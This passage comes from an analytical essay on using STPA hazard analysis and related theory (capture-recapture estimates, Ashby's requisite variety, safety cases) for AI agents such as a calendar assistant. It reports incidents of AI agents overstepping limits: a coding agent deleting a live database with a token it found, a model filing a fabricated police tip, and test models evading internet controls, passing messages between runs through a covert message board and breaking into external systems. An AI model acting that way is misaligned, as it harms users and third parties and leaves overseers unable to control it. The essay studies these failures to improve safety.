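At a workshop in March 2026, Thomas and colleagues reported that engineers had used STPA on a software design that Google had already approved and was ready to release. The engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work. Thomas and colleagues believe this prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region, though that is hard to verify. Nobody tried another method on the same design, so another careful review might have found the same flaws.

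They also report that analysts several times identified critical flaws weeks before they caused a major outage. This is stronger evidence that the findings were real, because the outages confirmed them. It also means that Google did not fix these flaws in time.

These comparisons cover vehicles, industrial plants and conventional software. For AI systems, Barrett and colleagues report that an earlier trial of STPA identified causes that unstructured methods may miss.

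### Language models as analysts

Analysts might find more hazards if each analysis took less effort. Language models can reduce that effort, as Hong and colleagues showed with their hiking chatbot. But Hong and colleagues could merge most of the generated hazards, so the length of a model's list is a poor measure of how much it covers.

Early results were poor when language models worked alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to perform STPA and FRAM. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers, but neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. Not building on earlier answers is a serious weakness in STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

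Ordinary software can supply some of the missing structure. In the tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The tool then creates a slot for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it can't skip one by accident.

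Five models analyzed an emergency brake for cars, a medical infusion pump and a controller for landing drones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o produced 45. The tool allows four entries for each control action, so Claude's average requires at least 46 control actions and GPT-4o's at least 12. The models evidently differed in how many control actions they put in the control structure, in how readily they ruled out an entry, or in both. Either way, GPT-4o's finished table would look complete to an engineer, even though another model listed four times as many unsafe control actions.

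When Tetteh and colleagues reran four models with different random seeds, the number of unsafe control actions each model listed usually varied by no more than 12%. An engineer who runs one model three times and gets three lists of similar length may wrongly conclude that little is missing.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. They had drawn up 21 principles for carrying out an analysis and 8 for managing the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. They then searched each analysis for phrases that matched these principles:

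| Models | Analysis principles found | Management principles found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The gap suggests that a stronger model makes a better analyst, but the high scores are not evidence of independent discovery, because both pairs' instructions already listed all 29 principles. In one run without the list, the weaker pair covered 6 of the 8 management principles, twice as many as with it. The difference was smaller over three runs, with averages of 4.7 without the list and 3.0 with it. Tetteh and colleagues take this to mean that a model examining such a tool can identify the dangers even if nobody names them in advance.

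Instructions made a clearer difference to the models' conduct. In 20 tests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a type of unsafe action, the 21 analysis principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Inventing fewer standards makes a model more trustworthy as an assistant, but the tests did not measure whether it finds more hazards.

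The results probably understate what current models can do, because the five models in the first comparison date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones are much more capable. A test against known accidents is still missing. A developer could give a current model the design of the coolant system or the fertiliser plant and check whether the model lists the cause of the accident. The developer would first have to make sure the model had not read about the accident in training, which is harder than keeping the news from a human team.

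### Estimating how many hazards remain

Ladkin complained that engineers cannot tell whether an analysis is complete. They can make a rough estimate from two independent analyses by using capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a later catch includes half the marked fish, they infer that it contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

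Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in a system and a second team finds 30, and 20 hazards are on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it was equally likely to find any hazard, its 30 hazards are also half of the total, which must be about 60. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

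Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain.

The same calculation works for the collision avoidance system. If matched entries are counted once, the analyst using STPA found 22 hazards and the other found 19, with 11 in common. The estimated total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The two lists contain 30 hazards between them, so about 8 would be on neither list. The paper's text gives 22, 21 and 13 instead, and with those figures the total is about 36, with about 6 on neither list.

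So the estimate depends on when two entries count as the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when comparing lists from different models. They first matched items by label, which made models appear to disagree completely when they had only used different names for the same controller. They then matched items by counting shared words, but this missed a large share of the matches, between 43 and 61 percentage points, compared with a program that matches sentences by meaning. In the example with 40 and 30 hazards, a strict matcher that found only 12 of the 20 shared hazards would raise the estimated total from 60 to 100.

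Invented hazards also raise it, because a false entry on one list is unlikely to appear on the other. Someone therefore has to remove the false entries first, which could take a long time with lists as long as the language models produced.

A more basic problem usually pushes the estimate in the other direction. The calculation assumes that a team is no more likely to find a hazard the other team found than one the other team missed. But some hazards are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone. Both teams find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too low.

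Suppose the system has 100 hazards, and 40 of them involve facts that neither team knows. The teams search among the other 60 and again find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60 hazards with 10 unfound, but 50 are actually unfound. The estimate would be the same if 400 hazards involved facts neither team knows, because the two teams' counts and their overlap would not change.

The collision avoidance study may contain an example, because neither analyst listed any hazards caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input. But the system is meant to warn a driver, who might come to rely on the automatic brakes and react more slowly to the warning. If that is a real hazard, both analysts missed it, and the estimate of 8 missing hazards does not account for a whole category that neither of them considered.

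Repeated runs of one language model are an extreme case. If two runs each list the same 45 unsafe control actions, the formula gives an estimated total of 45 × 45 / 45 = 45, so none appear to be left to find. A different model would make a better second team, though models trained on much the same text may still overlook the same unsafe control actions.

Occasionally the estimate is too high. If one team concentrates on broken parts and the other on misleading feedback, they will share few hazards even if together they find nearly all of them. This may have happened to some extent in the collision avoidance study, because the two methods directed the analysts' attention to different things. Two teams that use the same method and documents are much more likely to overlap too heavily, which makes the estimate too low. Their estimate is best treated as a minimum, so there may be more hazards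 to find even when it indicates that none remain.

Two teams of engineers working from the same descriptions of the calendar agent's three tools could find the 40 and 30 hazards in the example and never think of the interpreter. A third team that included a deaf employee and an office receptionist might list only 25 hazards and share just 10 of them with the first team. The estimated total would then rise to 40 × 25 / 10 = 100, and the designers would learn that they had been counting only the hazards engineers tend to see.

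## Whether designers can foresee what the agent cannot represent

However many people join the team, some hazards will stay off the list. For the calendar agent, it matters most whether the analysts tend to see what the agent misses. Its possible effects fall into four cases:

| | The agent can represent the effect | The agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts foresee it | An email tells colleagues about a medical appointment | A meeting moves away from an interpreter booked by telephone |
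| Analysts do not foresee it | A London meeting moves to four o'clock on a Friday in December, when the Jewish Sabbath has begun | A meeting moves to an earlier time, so a guard who relies on the calendar locks the floor with a cleaner inside |

To foresee an effect, analysts only need to know what kind of event can happen, such as a booking by telephone, not when it will happen.

If only the agent can represent an effect, as with the Sabbath, preventing it depends on whether the agent uses what it knows. If only the analysts foresee the effect, they can write a rule against it or add a source of information. If the agent can't represent the effect and the analysts don't foresee it, nobody will write a rule against it, although a rule written for another reason may happen to prevent it.

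### What analysts know and the agent does not

Analysts can ask the people who run a system about local facts. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found a token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete a storage volume that included the live database. Somebody at PocketOS presumably knew what was on that volume, and an analyst who asked what the agent could delete would have had a good chance of finding that person.

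Analysts can also read the descriptions of the agent's tools and see what its inputs leave out, such as telephone bookings.

Theory offers another way to predict such gaps. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must keep track of to do its tasks well, and treats each prediction as a bet. Suppose two meetings look identical in the calendar, but earlier messages make it 90% likely that the first has an interpreter and only 10% likely that the second does. An agent that remembers the messages can bet "yes" on the first and "no" on the second, and will be right 90% of the time. An agent that doesn't remember the difference must bet the same way on both, so it will be right half the time if the two kinds of meeting are equally common. An agent that does nearly as well as possible on many such bets must therefore remember most of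 these differences.

This reasoning works only if the difference affects the agent's score. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. If developers train and test a calendar agent only on whether it removes conflicts, it can succeed without keeping track of interpreters. Analysts can look for things that the tasks never test, but this search shows only where gaps are likely. The agent may still represent some of those things, since language models learn many facts that no particular task requires.

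Analysts also don't have to list every cause. Barrett and colleagues recommend working from effects back to causes, because this keeps the analysis of a particular system manageable. H-3, the hazard that a meeting and its support end up at different times, applies whether people book an interpreter by telephone, by letter or in a chat in the corridor. An analyst who started with the causes would have to think of each booking method separately.

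### Removing an ability

Designers can even prevent effects that nobody has foreseen. If an effect requires a certain ability, an agent without that ability can't cause it.

The case of a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how hazard analysis differs from a list of forbidden actions. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting a form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

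A browser that could read pages but send nothing back would have prevented the tip, even if its designers had never thought of the police. It would also have prevented false job applications and restaurant bookings. But the model was assigned to carry out example tasks on web pages, and such a browser would have made many of them impossible.

Limits can also contain harm that has already begun. *Bounded AI might be viable* argues that an upper bound on a system's capabilities and effects ensures people have at least some ability to interrupt the system before an accident escalates. For example, if the calendar agent can move only five meetings an hour and somebody checks its work every hour, it can disrupt at most five meetings between checks.

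The argument from removed abilities is the best reason to think that designers can protect people from effects they have not imagined. But it has several limits:

- **The ability must really be gone.** At PocketOS, taking away a tool for deleting storage would not have helped while the agent could still read a file containing the token. Analysts have to ask what the agent can reach as well as what they have given it.
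- **No other ability may do the same job.** A calendar agent that cannot send email can still reveal a medical appointment in the description of a meeting.
- **The removal can cause harm of its own.** If the agent can move meetings but not send email, attendees may arrive at the old time.
- **The agent must be able to do without it.** The calendar agent has to move meetings, and that is the ability that harms the interpreter.

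Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a finer restriction, in which designers limit which features of the environment an agent may change. A calendar agent could be allowed to change a meeting's time but not its description. This would prevent the agent from exposing private information by editing the description, but it would not help the interpreter, who depends on the time.

### The analysts' own blind spots

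Analysts, like the agent, work from an incomplete model of the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that testing in a simulator doesn't fully solve this problem, because designers also build the simulator and may leave out the same things.

They add that side effects are usually hard to identify at design time if they don't stop the agent from finishing its task. Effects that do stop it are easier to notice. In Boston, for example, self-driving cars halted for seagulls that refused to move. The cars were programmed not to hit obstacles, but their software lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. Developers added this knowledge later. Most human drivers could have supplied it at the start, but the developers did not think to use it. The gap was obvious because the cars stood still. A similar gap is harder to notice when a calendar agent moves a meeting but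 not the interpreter booked for it, because the agent still reports success.

Analysts may also have the same gaps as the agent. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the staff believed that the models had no internet access and told the models so. The overlap may be greater if the analyst is a language model. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* warns that a model that critiques its own answers may not detect its blind spots, because the critic has them too.

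Using a different model may not fully solve this. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, their internal states correspond exactly, so neither makes a distinction that the other lacks. Large language models are far from minimal, so two of them can represent different things, but training them on the same tasks does not push either to learn what those tasks leave out.

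General-purpose agents are harder to analyze because they work in settings that nobody has described. Analysts of a calendar agent can spend a day in the office asking people how they use their calendars, but they couldn't do this for an agent that visits randomly selected web pages. They can still examine general actions such as submitting a form, but they know less about who will receive it and what that person might do.

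The case for analysis before release is therefore much stronger for narrow agents. Most of what the calendar agent misses is familiar to somebody in or near the office, and the analysts can find that person. When an agent works in a wider range of settings, it and its analysts will probably fail to foresee more of its effects.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose conditions for a controller appear in STAMP, also proved a limit on what any controller can achieve. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents this limit as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, which represents a response. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

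Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gives the same response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome.

Suppose the table has *r* rows and *c* columns. Each outcome can appear at most once per column, so it can appear at most *c* times in the whole table. The regulator can therefore use it for at most *c* disturbances. To cover all *r* rows, the regulator needs at least

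*r* / *c*

different outcomes. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, which leave at least three outcomes. With 16 disturbances and four responses, at least four outcomes remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator can achieve it for at most four disturbances, and the other 12 end badly.

Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measures it with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Sixteen disturbances are 4 bits and four responses are 2 bits, so at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits of variety remain, which again means four outcomes.

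For the calendar agent, the disturbances could be the situations a meeting can be in. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether an interpreter is booked, give 2⁴ = 16 situations. The agent might have four responses: move the meeting earlier, move it later, leave it alone, or refer the conflict to the user.

The regulator in the game always knows which row the other player has chosen, but the agent doesn't always know which situation it faces. If it can't tell whether a meeting has an interpreter, it must respond the same way in both cases, and under Ashby's assumption this leads to two different outcomes. An agent that can observe only one of the four facts can only divide the 16 situations into two groups of eight. It must give the same response to every situation in a group, so at least eight outcomes remain, even though it has four responses to choose from. Ashby argues more generally that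 a regulator's capacity to carry information limits how much it can control.

The law can also describe the people and software that keep an agent in check. In this version, the agent's actions are the disturbances and the safeguards are the responses:

| Agent's actions | Safeguards' responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

To make a single outcome possible, the designers can either quadruple the number of responses or remove 12 of the agent's actions. Removing actions is often easier, especially if nobody knows what the extra responses should be.

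But the agent is also a regulator, because it has to handle conflicts in people's calendars. If the designers cut its four responses to two, the minimum number of possible outcomes across its 16 situations rises from four to eight. Restricting an agent can therefore make it easier to oversee but worse at its job.

Ashby compares two ways for an organism to defend itself. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and choose a suitable parry for each attack. A tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of blow without any information about them. Checking each of an agent's actions is like fencing, while removing an ability is more like wearing a shell.

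The law concerns only the number of possible outcomes, so it does not prove that every unforeseen disturbance causes harm. All four remaining outcomes might be acceptable. Having enough responses also does not guarantee success, because a company could have 16 safeguards and still lack one that helps the interpreter.

The assumption about columns also often fails in practice. For example, most attendees don't care whether a meeting moves because of a medical appointment or a train. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r* / (*k* × *c*). With *k* = 2, the 16 disturbances and four responses could leave only two outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements but usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

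Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general empirical truth can miss ways of building effective controllers. Ashby would accept part of this criticism, since he writes that the law concerns possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. The law applies to a particular agent only if the table describes that agent's situation.

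Analysts also have to draw up the table themselves. If they don't think of interpreters, they will count eight situations instead of 16 and calculate a minimum of two outcomes instead of four. They therefore can't use the law to find a disturbance they have missed, and missing one makes the result look better.

### Long's objection

Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, doubts that analysts can even define the problem for advanced AI. Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In November 2026, Long argued that it isn't clear how to apply such methods to highly capable AI systems, or whether they work, because trying to apply them immediately raises difficult scientific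 questions.

According to Long, researchers study these questions in agent foundations, a theoretical field about what agents are and how they reason about a world they belong to. Long links this to a wider disagreement between people who think that making AI safe requires deep discoveries about intelligence and people who would rely on methods that engineers have refined over decades.

Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to define its boundary. They also specify its operational design domain, the conditions in which they expect it to work, and they usually concentrate on its intended use. For the calendar agent, the domain could be one company's calendars and the intended use could be resolving conflicts. An assistant that can use any website for any purpose has no obvious domain, because a description of everything it might encounter would exclude almost nothing.

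The boundary between an agent and its environment is also hard to draw. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* argues that, for a language model, this boundary is clear only within a single session with a user. Beyond that session, the model's answers can influence what people do, and developers may train later models on the conversations.

A security incident at OpenAI in 2026 made this a practical problem. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how models in the company's cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models turned an internal software service into a message board and shared discoveries between runs that should have been independent. They eventually broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data.

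Autio asks whether the agent in this incident was the model's weights, a single running copy, the copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole group communicating through the message board. Developers who blame the weights might retrain the model, while those who blame the group might cut the connection between runs. An analyst who drew the boundary around a single run could have missed the message board.

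STPA can handle part of this problem without a theory of agency. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around what the designers control, and OpenAI controlled the test runs and the software service they shared. A control structure that included the service would have shown that several runs could read from and write to it. The analysts could then have asked what would happen if one run left a message for another, without deciding whether the runs together counted as one agent. This approach works less well if the agent copies itself onto computers that its designers don't control.

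Singh (2026) similarly argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the people who build and deploy agents remain responsible for keeping them within limits, even if they did not anticipate what the agents would do. They can accept this responsibility without deciding where the agent ends, but they need to know which limits to set.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) is more optimistic than Long. It proposes safety cases for both narrow and general-purpose AI that would keep established principles, such as attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. It also emphasises new hazardous behaviours and the open-ended settings in which companies deploy the most advanced models. This is a reasonable account of what a safety case should cover, but Long questions whether anyone knows how to cover it.

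Barrett and colleagues wrote eleven months before Long raised this objection, but their claims are narrow enough to largely withstand it. They write that they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find every hazard, and they leave open whether their framework applies to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Human organisations give them some hope, since a chief executive can control a company whose thousands of employees collectively know and can do far more than the executive. But they acknowledge that an AI system may differ greatly from a company in its speed and in how widely it can deceive people.

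Barrett and colleagues also consider the possibility that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced system, in which case no effective control structure exists. They argue that trying to draw one could still help designers understand that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. For example, the analysts might find that no available feedback could reveal a dangerous plan before the system carried it out.

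This is a good reply, but it gives the method a role that the same paper avoids elsewhere, where it says the framework is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. If analysts can't find a way to control a system, its designers have a strong reason to stop, but a system that looks controllable on paper may still be uncontrollable for a reason the analysts haven't thought of. Long's objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that an advanced system is safe than against a warning that it is not.

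### What the agent and the analysts could tell each other

Together, the agent and the analysts may know of more kinds of harm than either does alone. Suppose moving meetings can cause 100 kinds of harm, of which the analysts foresee 60 and the agent can represent 50. If the analysts foresee all 50 that the agent can represent, the combined total is 60. If they have only 10 in common, the total is 100. If the overlap is what chance would produce, they share 30 and the total is 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. Shared documents and assumptions increase the overlap and so move the total towards 60.

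Even 80 would overstate how many kinds of harm they prevent. The agent may know when the Sabbath begins but not think of it when choosing a new time. The designers could draw on such knowledge by having a fresh copy of the model look at a sample of planned moves and list who might be worse off. The analysts could discard the implausible answers and add the rest to their list of losses. A single remark about a Friday meeting could then lead them to have every meeting checked for conflicts with religious observance.

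The analysts could also tell the agent that people often book interpreters by telephone, so the absence of a booking from the calendar is weak evidence that none exists. They would have to check that the agent understood this as they meant it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that methods in which people give an agent feedback usually assume that the people and the agent describe the situation in the same terms, which may not be true. For example, an agent might take "support" to mean technical support and ask only about projectors.

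The OpenAI incident shows how knowledge can fail to reach the people who need it. According to Singh, security staff discovered the message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents' activity later disrupted the software service, which OpenAI took offline. The people leading the response to that disruption did not know about the message board. After they fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access, the tests resumed and the agents set up a message board again. The agents were passing discoveries from one run to the next, and the staff meant to oversee them each knew only part of what was happening.

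Timing also matters in the interpreter case, because the analysts finish most of their work before anyone makes the booking. They know only that people make arrangements by telephone. The agent is running when the booking exists, but nothing in its task leads it to ask about such arrangements. If the analysts write the question and the agent sends it before each move, it will reach the deaf attendee, who knows about the booking.
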